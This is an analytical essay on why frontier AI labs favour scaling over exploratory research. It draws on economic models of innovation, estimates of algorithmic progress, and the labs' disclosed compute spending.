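*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes how a company can also stop exploring without ever deciding to. Exploitation is the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows. Its returns come sooner and are more certain than those of exploration, and it is easier to tell which decision produced them. Success makes people better at the existing method, which makes the next use of it more rewarding. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that a better one always looks worse, because nobody there has had enough practice with the better one. A new architecture faces this problem when it competes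 with the transformer, which engineers have been tuning since 2017.

March illustrated the drawback with a simulation. Fifty people have beliefs about 30 facts, and an official code records the organisation's accepted beliefs about the same facts. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code shifts towards the beliefs of people who are more accurate than it is. The organisation's beliefs ended up most accurate when people adopted the code slowly, because their differences lasted long enough to improve the code.

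March then let the facts change. If nobody joined or left, everyone came to agree, learning stopped, and the accuracy of the code eventually fell to chance. Moderate staff turnover prevented this, although it would have helped much less if the organisation had hired people who already agreed with the code. The simulation is very simple and isn't evidence about any real company, but it suggests a risk for a lab that recruits mainly people who are good at the current methods.

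March also found an exception. If only the best performer wins, taking risks can help a firm even when it lowers average performance, and the benefit grows with the number of competitors. In the invented example, suppose the labs are equally good, only the best model earns money, and a successful exploration always produces the best model. A lab that explores then has a 10% chance of coming first. If five labs all scale, each has a 20% chance, so scaling is better. With twenty labs that chance falls to 5%, and exploring becomes better.

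There are only a few frontier labs, so by this reasoning the leaders have little to gain from gambling. A lab that has fallen behind, however, will lose if it does the same as everyone else. March expected such labs to take more risks, forcing the leaders to do so too. If he is right, exploration should be most common among weaker labs and newcomers, and heavy exploration by a leader would be evidence that it believes gains from the current methods are running out.

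### Races and crowded research fields

Other economists have studied both how much research companies do and which inventions they choose to work on. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) starts with the long neglect of alternatives to petrol cars. Many people expected the alternatives to have a large market one day, but almost all research went into improving petrol cars.

In Acemoglu's simplest example, a scientist divides their time between a technology that sells now and an alternative that can't be sold yet. There are two periods. In the second, the alternative replaces the current technology with probability p. Before then, with probability v, someone else improves on the scientist's invention and takes all further income from it. If the scientist spends a share x of their time on the current technology, the expected return is

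$$\pi(x) = (1+\lambda)\Big\{h(x)\,[1+(1-p)(1-v)] + h(1-x)\,p(1-v)\Big\}$$

Here h gives the chance of success for a given amount of time, and 1 + λ is the quality of an improved product. The leading 1 in the square brackets is first-period income, which can come only from the current technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.5 and v = 0.8. If we leave out the common factor 1 + λ, success with the current technology is worth 1.1 to the scientist and success with the alternative 0.1, a ratio of 11 to 1. Society also benefits from the improvements that other people build on the invention. If each improvement raises quality by half, the values to society are 1.7 and 0.7, a ratio of less than 2.5 to 1. The scientist therefore spends too little time on the alternative, and none as v approaches 1.

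Frontier models overtake each other quickly, which suggests a high v. But the analogy with AI is imperfect, because Acemoglu's example relies on an outside event, such as a change in consumer tastes, to make the alternative worth selling. A sufficiently good new AI method could create its own market, and the lab could sell it at once. The theory fits best when an idea is promising but still years from competing with current methods, which may be true of networks that keep learning after release. Even in Acemoglu's fuller model, the market clearly produces too little diversity only if a switch of technology is likely enough.

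Competition can also push companies towards quick results. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, imagine a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6 that target the same disease. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first has reduced the need for it. Developing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, and the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. With many firms at work, both inventions will arrive soon, so society is better off getting the vaccine first.

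But suppose the drug is twice as easy to discover. A firm working on the drug then expects to earn 12 for every 10 it would earn from the vaccine over the same time. It can't count on the second invention to make up the difference, because with N firms competing, its chance of winning that one is only 1/N. So the firms choose the drug. More money makes the problem worse, because a more lucrative field attracts more firms and makes being first at something matter more. On this theory, the commercial race that followed ChatGPT would have increased the total amount of AI research while pushing more of it towards quick improvements.

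Bryan and colleagues tested their model on the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments introduced large vaccine subsidies. They estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the socially best allocation. Most of that gap disappeared when they assumed that firms would capture the full social value of their inventions, though racing still accounted for some of it. If AI research is similar, spillovers are a bigger obstacle to exploration than racing is.

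Researchers can crowd into one area even when there is no quick, inferior option. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show this with two researchers and two problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving one problem is worth 1.5 and solving the other is worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving the problem they choose, and if both work on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that it gets solved. Splitting up produces 1.25 on average, while both working on the more valuable problem produces only 1.125. But each researcher can expect 0.56 from competing for the more valuable problem and only 0.5 from working alone on the other, so both choose the more valuable one. Neither takes into account that competing for the same problem lowers the other's chance of winning.

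This theory would apply whether five labs were all improving reasoning models or all chasing the same fashionable alternative. Racing also doesn't always favour easy work. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) found that firms also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. A lab that thought it could keep a new method secret for years might explore more than is good for society, so we can't tell from theory alone whether labs explore too little or too much.

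### Investors and lenders

A frontier lab spends other people's money, and different investors want different kinds of risk. A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest. In the invented example, a lab that borrows one unit at 10% interest to scale can always repay the 1.1 it owes. A lab that borrows one unit to explore can repay only one time in ten, so the lender would have to demand at least 10 after a success to break even. If the lab keeps only 40% of a discovery's value, it would have only 8 to repay with, so no lender could expect to break even.

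Shareholders are better placed than lenders to fund risky research, because they share in a large gain and can spread their money across many projects. A fund that backs twenty independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Shares are therefore suited to funding exploration, while debt is suited to scaling. As labs borrow more, their lenders have more reason to want a forecast, which a scaling law provides.

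But even a lab that scales can forecast its revenue, which lenders care about, much less reliably than its pretraining loss. A lab researcher told Fortune that each new model will almost certainly bring in more revenue, but that the labs have so much debt that slightly misjudging the increase could decide whether a company survives. The example assumes that scaling returns a certain 1.3, so it makes scaling look safer than it is.

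Arrow thought that large corporations could partly solve the problem by running many research projects, each small compared with their revenue, which would make them their own insurers. Nelson argued in 1959 that companies with a wide range of products were better placed to do research because they have more ways to use an unexpected result. Both arguments suggest that Google DeepMind, as part of a much larger company, should find it easier to explore than OpenAI or Anthropic. But testing a new recipe at full scale is no longer a small project, even for Google.

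Some investors do fund unproven research ideas. Sequoia Capital backed Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded to look for AI that learns from less data. Start-ups like this, which raise money to pursue a research idea before they have a product or revenue, are often called neolabs. According to Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, these researcher-led companies have raised over $40 billion in three years. The theory would lead us to expect such funding to come from shareholders who back several companies.

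### Why a large lab might explore anyway

A good idea is worth more to a company that spends more on compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result saves a company $5 million if it would have spent $10 million, and $5 billion if it would have spent $10 billion. In Arrow's model, too, the reward for a modest cost saving is the saving per unit multiplied by the number of units sold. A lab that has scaled up should therefore want more research.

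This applies most clearly to refinement, since the lab can use the result in its next training run. A replacement for the current recipe would be just as valuable only if it ran well on chips the lab already had. Labs can also use their compute to look for better methods. *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* argues that efficiency is easy to measure, for example as loss per unit of compute, so a lab can run an automated search for algorithms that improve it. If that works, scaling and research are partly the same investment. But a search that rewards lower loss per unit of compute may miss ideas that are better only by some other measure.

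A large lab could also wait for someone else to explore, and then buy or copy whatever works. Neolabs have more reason to explore if they expect a frontier lab to buy them at a good price, because they would keep more of what their discoveries are worth, and less reason if they expect it to copy them. A large lab that waits still has to pay researchers who can recognise a good outside idea and reproduce it.

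Radical Ventures expects big labs to leave one alternative, diffusion language models, mostly to others because the labs' existing research plans are so productive. The labs may be sensibly waiting, or they may be in the trap March described, in which skill with an old method makes every new one look bad. Scaling may also have the higher expected return, in which case there is no market failure to explain. An outsider can't tell these three cases apart, so a lab's decision to scale isn't evidence that it is neglecting something better.

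### Paying for breakthroughs

If labs underinvest in exploration because they keep too little of the benefit, someone could pay them more for success. In April 2026, Alex Wang's *Put a price on research breakthroughs* proposed a way to do this that is meant to benefit frontier labs, neolabs and investors.

In the invented example, a prize of 5 would make exploration worth as much as scaling. A lab that makes a discovery keeps 8 of its value, so the prize would raise its gain to 13, and a 10% chance of 13 is worth 1.3, the same as scaling. A larger prize would make exploration the better choice. If five labs competed for one discovery and one prize, each would have only about an 8.2% chance of winning, and the prize would have to be about 7.9 to match scaling.

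Selling a breakthrough is harder than this arithmetic suggests. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing, which Arrow called a fundamental paradox. A neolab that explains its idea to a frontier lab to agree a price may have given the idea away. Fixing a price in advance for a defined result would help, since the neolab could prove that its method works before revealing how. But an inventor paid by results gets nothing after a failure. Arrow saw this as a serious risk that inventors could only partly hedge, so neolabs would still need investors to fund the attempts that fail.

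Prizes can also reward the wrong research. Bryan and Lemus conclude that patents and prizes may not steer firms in the right direction even if they produce the right amount of research, because a good policy would have to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. In an earlier abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution (2017), they warn that such policies can do worse than no policy. Bryan and colleagues likewise find that raising rewards across a field draws in more firms and worsens the rush towards quick projects. They recommend committing in advance to buy an invention at a price based on its value before any substitute exists, subsidising the neglected kind of research directly, or letting competitors do the research together.

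A useful AI prize would therefore have to pay much more for a new recipe than for another refinement, and the sponsor would have to define the difference before anyone had found the new recipe. The sponsor would also have to choose how large a model the method must work on. If a small model were enough, the sponsor might pay for an advantage that shrinks with scale, as the new optimisers' advantage did when Wen, Hall and colleagues retested them. If the method had to work on a full-sized model, a neolab would need a frontier lab's compute to claim the prize.

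## Where progress came from: compute or better methods

According to the most widely used estimate, compute contributed more than better methods to AI progress in the decade to 2023. Methods have probably contributed more since then, and Anthropic's chief science officer now says so outright. Compute's contribution therefore probably doesn't fully explain the labs' preference for scaling. But estimates of how fast methods improve range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, mostly because researchers measure different things.

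### Counting better methods as extra compute

Researchers compare compute with better methods by estimating how much compute a better method saves. If a new method reaches the same pretraining loss with a third of the compute, adopting it has the same effect as tripling compute under the old method. A lab's effective compute is A × C, where C is the compute it actually uses and A is the multiplier from better methods, and algorithmic progress is the growth of A.

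The standard estimate of how fast methods improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected published results for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which each year's methods make parameters and data more effective. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. At that rate, matching the result of a training run that costs $80 million today would cost about $10 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

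Better methods increased effective compute 22,000-fold over the whole period. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, methods account for about 38% of the growth in effective compute and added compute for 62%.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. It also comes from whatever models people happened to publish, and because the largest training runs tend to use the best methods, the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill of MIT corrected for this in 2025 and found that the gain from methods might be ten times smaller.

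### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retrained it to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The two biggest savings, each a factor of about 1.9, came from using the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent and from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved 1.17. Newer learning-rate schedules made a difference of under 5%. The papers that introduced such improvements had usually reported larger gains.

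These savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four of the changes predicts that a transformer with all four older parts would need 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

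At this size, even a modern transformer needed only six to eight times less compute than an LSTM, the design it replaced. Adding other papers' figures for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixtures of experts brought the total saving to about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

The team accounted for most of the gap by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount of training compute they assumed for 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' recommended balance of parameters and data with Chinchilla's cut it by another factor of 3.7, close to the 3.4 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies for Gopher. Everything else the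 team tested contributed a combined factor of 2.6. Together, these changes cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year.

A little algebra explains how a modest advantage can become so large. Leave aside the part of the loss that no method can remove, and suppose the old method's loss falls with compute as C^(−a) and the new one's as C^(−b), with b greater than a. The new method's saving is then

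$$G(C) = G_0\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{b/a - 1}$$

where G₀ is the saving at some starting budget C₀. If b is 1.3 times a, to take an invented figure, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving about eight times as large. A method that saved a factor of 5 in the laboratory would save a factor of 40 in production.

The figure of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale results. It is extrapolated from small networks across several powers of ten, and a slight error in either exponent would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs, so LSTMs might scale better with more tuning. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930 for the same period, twice the figure in its main text. But even if the total is off by a factor of several, one change of architecture still accounts for far more of it than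 the dozens of later improvements to the transformer.

### Why the credit can't be divided exactly

When a method's advantage depends on scale, the split between compute and methods depends on which we count first, and either order is valid. If a lab adopts the invented method above and also increases compute a thousandfold, it ends up with the equivalent of about 40,000 times the compute under the old method. If we count the method first, it gets credit for a factor of 5, which is 15% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, but if we count the extra compute first, the method gets credit for a factor of 40, or 35%.

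The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, with no new inventions along the way. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over the transformer stays at a constant factor of two.

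Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this matters less for labs' own measurements. Davidson guesses that a company compares each new model with its own recent methods. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. If the older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new methods with only 10^25 operations, it might have found a gain of 2.5 times. The growth in compute inflates the figure, but much less over one year than over a decade.

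Better methods have mostly benefited those who could afford to use them at scale, so a frontier lab can reasonably report fast algorithmic progress while a university group working with small models sees hardly any. Gundlach and colleagues find that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over the same period.

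### From twofold to sixtyfold a year

Later estimates cover more than pretraining loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No benchmark is useful for long, because the early models all fail it and the later ones all pass. They therefore gave every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D on the same scale, and fitted

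$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models that were tested on both.

With this scale, the group estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is higher than the older threefold figure, as expected, because benchmarks capture gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training that pretraining loss misses. But the method reduces everything a model can do to a single number. Models from Google DeepMind, which funded the work, do better than predicted on a test involving images, while Anthropic's do better than predicted on a coding test.

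The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

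In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose the first model to reach some level uses 10^26 operations, but a more careful lab could have used 2 × 10^25. If another company reaches the same level a year later with 4 × 10^24, the compute used to reach it has fallen 25-fold, but the best available methods have improved only fivefold.

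Followers can also distil a stronger model, whose own training compute doesn't appear in their total. Scher's figure is therefore a poor measure of research productivity, though it is reasonable for tracking how quickly the compute needed to match a leader falls. If the figure is even roughly right, a lab that scales up keeps less of the return than a lab with a secret method might hope to keep.

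Data is the other big source of disagreement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They couldn't compare loss because the models had learned from different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by only 3.7. If the two gains multiply, compute efficiency improved by about 1.9 times a year.

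That budget is at least a million times smaller than a frontier lab's, so any recipe whose benefit grows with scale would look less effective here than it is. The comparison also starts in 2019, after the transformer was introduced. Its main finding is still plausible. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and they suggest that better data may explain part of the gap between their total and the older figure of 22,000.

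| Estimate | Period | What got cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Benchmark scores of small models, through better data and recipes | about 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Pretraining results of published models | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | about 6× |
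| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with a level another model had reached | 16–60× |

Steven Byrnes gives a further reason for caution in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers several different things. Some are improvements to how a network learns, such as the transformer. Some are engineering optimisations that do the same calculation faster, and these eventually hit a limit because a chip can't exceed full efficiency. Others are improvements in data. Byrnes also separates out changes that let a model do something new, which are poorly described as savings in compute.

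Counting training operations can miss entire kinds of progress. FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer, saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so Gundlach and colleagues' measure doesn't count it. They also leave out reasoning models. Another estimate they cite puts the gain from these models as equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they use much more computing for each answer.

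### Does added compute still buy as much?

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become unreliable. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. Hooker cites Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker also notes that pretraining loss does not fully predict how useful a model will be, and argues that better data and more computing when a model is used can improve results without a larger training run. On this view, labs that rely on ever larger training runs are spending more for smaller gains and neglecting cheaper ways to improve.

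Comparing the models by size somewhat overstates the gain from better methods. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model used about a fifth of the larger one's compute, which is an impressive reduction, but it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. The example also doesn't show how much the better recipe would gain from more compute. Meta released larger versions of Llama 3 that performed better still. Methods that improve small models usually improve large ones too, which gives a lab more reason to scale.

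Pretraining has since done better than Hooker's title suggests. Raschka takes the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as confirmation that pretraining hasn't plateaued. But the sharp fall in loss during 2026 didn't necessarily come from more compute. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. On gw's account, the company fixed those problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then used the compute it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, refinement and scaling both lowered the loss, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

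Anthropic's Kaplan was more explicit, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he says this is why most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

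This is close to Hooker's position on training runs, and it comes from someone well placed to know. But it is imprecise, because Anthropic published no breakdown of how much each method contributed. The statement also covers only most of the year's models, and a commenter replying to backslashN noted that it would still be true if the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute. An outside estimate in the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes most overall progress to methods, perhaps 60% or 80%, but this is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

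Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Research can therefore become more expensive even if the final training run stays the same size.

### If compute stopped growing so fast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow if experiments were the only thing limiting research. They wanted to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and methods improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

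$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute a lab uses for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much additional experiments help, and β determines how much harder new ideas get to find as methods improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Methods still improve as ideas get harder to find, but they improve steadily only if the compute used for experiments keeps growing.

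Next, suppose a lab divides its research compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the same rate g. If each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, even if better methods had accounted for most of it, because the λ/β term attributed to methods also depends on the growth of compute.

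Whitfill and colleagues then applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With the slowdown, models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years.

They tested one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the training method was the same and only compute varied. The time horizon rose with compute along much the same slope in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This supports the link between compute and capability under a fixed method, but provides no evidence for the more important assumption that experiments alone determine how fast methods improve.

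The results are sensitive to that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a version in which researchers' labour matters. Suppose, with invented values, that λ/β is 1 and that research depends equally on experiments and labour. If compute growth halves while labour keeps growing at the old rate, the time horizon grows at about 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. Labour might grow very quickly if AI systems could do the researchers' work, but the paper's main model excludes that possibility by design.

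The historical premise is also doubtful. The model treats the time horizon as growing at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Unless compute also began growing faster around then, something else contributed, probably reasoning models. An advance like that can raise capability for a while without a matching increase in compute, so the forecast delays look more like the result of a slowdown with no new breakthroughs.

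### How much of this was exploration?

Gundlach and colleagues' figures are surprisingly strong evidence for the value of exploratory research. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain they measured by 2023. They estimate that a lab that had continued to refine and scale LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to keep up. They suggest that future progress may also depend more on new architectures than on gradual improvements to existing ones.

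Since the transformer arrived, most measured gains have come from refinements such as better data, better ratios of data to parameters, and better optimisers. Reasoning models are the main exception. This record shows that research produces gains, and that refinement does so reliably. Labs may have found the best available balance between refinement and fundamental research, or they may not have found another advance as important as the transformer because they have looked so little for one.

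These studies can't distinguish the two, because they count only methods that worked and were adopted. A hundred failed attempts to replace the LSTM would greatly affect whether the search was worth funding, but they wouldn't change the transformer's figure of 352. The estimates also give average gains from past research, but a lab deciding what to fund next needs to know what one more exploratory project would add. The studies also don't give the odds of success, which were decisive in the economists' examples.

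Past progress also gives little reason to treat compute and research as rivals. The transformer and the scaling that followed would each have achieved far less without the other. Experiments use the same chips as training runs, so a lab that buys more chips may be paying for scaling, refinement or exploration, and we can tell which only from how it uses them.

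## Spending records: what labs and investors pay for

Frontier labs rarely disclose how they use their chips, so outsiders rely on leaked investor documents, stock market filings and, since September 2026, one week of figures from Anthropic. These records show that final training runs account for only a small part of a lab's research compute, but not whether the rest goes to refinement or exploration. Investors have put a great deal of money into neolabs that promise exploration, though some are building much the same kind of model as the frontier labs.

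### How OpenAI used its compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion renting compute in 2024. About $1.8 billion went to inference (running finished models for customers) and $5 billion to R&D. The figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Press reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but OpenAI's accounts had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the research figure. It then combined training and research into the $5 billion R&D total because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

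Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, would cost about $350 million. The estimates for all the final runs add up to roughly $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

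Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those filings to repeat the exercise:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
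| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The share MiniMax spends on final training runs drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it properly.

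The other 80 or 90% goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that a company never releases. Denain and Wu call the work that leads up to a final run "exploration", but they use the word more broadly than Sutton or Sutskever would. Much of this work tests refinements on small models before a large run. A test of a new data mixture and a test of a replacement for the transformer would look the same in these accounts. OpenAI could have spent 2% of its 2024 R&D compute budget ($100 million) or 40% ($2 billion) on possible replacements, and either amount would be consistent with the table.

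The shares also refer to spending, and experiments perform fewer computing operations per dollar than final runs do, because chips sit idle while researchers fix a failed job or decide what to try next. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

By 2025, serving customers took up a much larger share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion, which implies about $8 billion for each. Inference spending had therefore grown about 4.5-fold in a year, while R&D spending had grown by about 60%.

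R&D spending grew even though the largest training run didn't. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more compute to develop, including experiments. A lab can spend more on research while scaling back its final runs, as OpenAI seems to have done for a while.

### Anthropic's figures for one week

Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Most of its compute spending in 2025 went on research and training, a larger share than at OpenAI.

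On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that compute matters to that proposal because it is one of the easiest parts of AI research for an outsider to verify.

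Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two percentages may overlap, since safety work is defined by its purpose and AI-driven research by who directs it. They suit the policies Anthropic was discussing, such as reserving compute for safety or capping how much AI research agents may use, but they don't separate work that refines existing methods from work that explores new ones.

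A single week is also a small sample. Labs train their largest models in bursts, and a big run during the chosen week would reduce the share of everything else. Both percentages also leave out the compute used to serve customers. If serving customers took half of Anthropic's chips that week, safety work would have used 3% of the total.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its 6% share of compute isn't a good measure of the effort that goes into it. The same caution applies to exploration, since a few researchers working on a new architecture with small models would barely show up in these figures. To find out how much a lab explores, an outsider would also need to know how its researchers spend their time.

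Even a lab that wanted to report how its spending divides between scaling and fundamental research would need a definition that others accept. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define a simpler category, compute that makes AI more capable. They wanted experts to agree on most cases and companies to be unable to evade the definition by relabelling their work, so they chose to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little. Under their approach, a better optimiser and a replacement for the transformer would presumably both count. Separating scaling from fundamental research would be harder, because an auditor would have to judge how ambitious a project is before anyone knows whether it will work. The classification could also change over time, as with OpenAI's work on o1, which would have counted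 as exploration one year and as scaling the next.

More financial records are coming. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its stock market prospectus by 27 October. But the filings by MiniMax and Z.ai gave only a total for R&D compute, which Denain and Wu had to divide up themselves.

### Long contracts

OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts. In September 2026, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, put the total value of OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Parekh reported that by October, Anthropic's draft prospectus showed a compute bill that could also reach $750 billion, including $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's cloud service and more than $160 billion for TPUs, Google-designed AI chips supplied by Broadcom.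 Up to $150 billion of the total was still under negotiation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, though, and had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Even so, the $750 billion in contracts equals more than eleven years of revenue at that rate. If Anthropic spread the payments evenly over, say, ten years, it would owe $75 billion a year, which is more than the July rate, so the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing.

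You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. Long contracts make it costly for a lab to leave that loop. A research programme that might produce a new kind of model in five years won't help the lab make next year's payments, but a more capable version of its existing model probably will. So the lab's managers could believe in the programme and still put off funding it.

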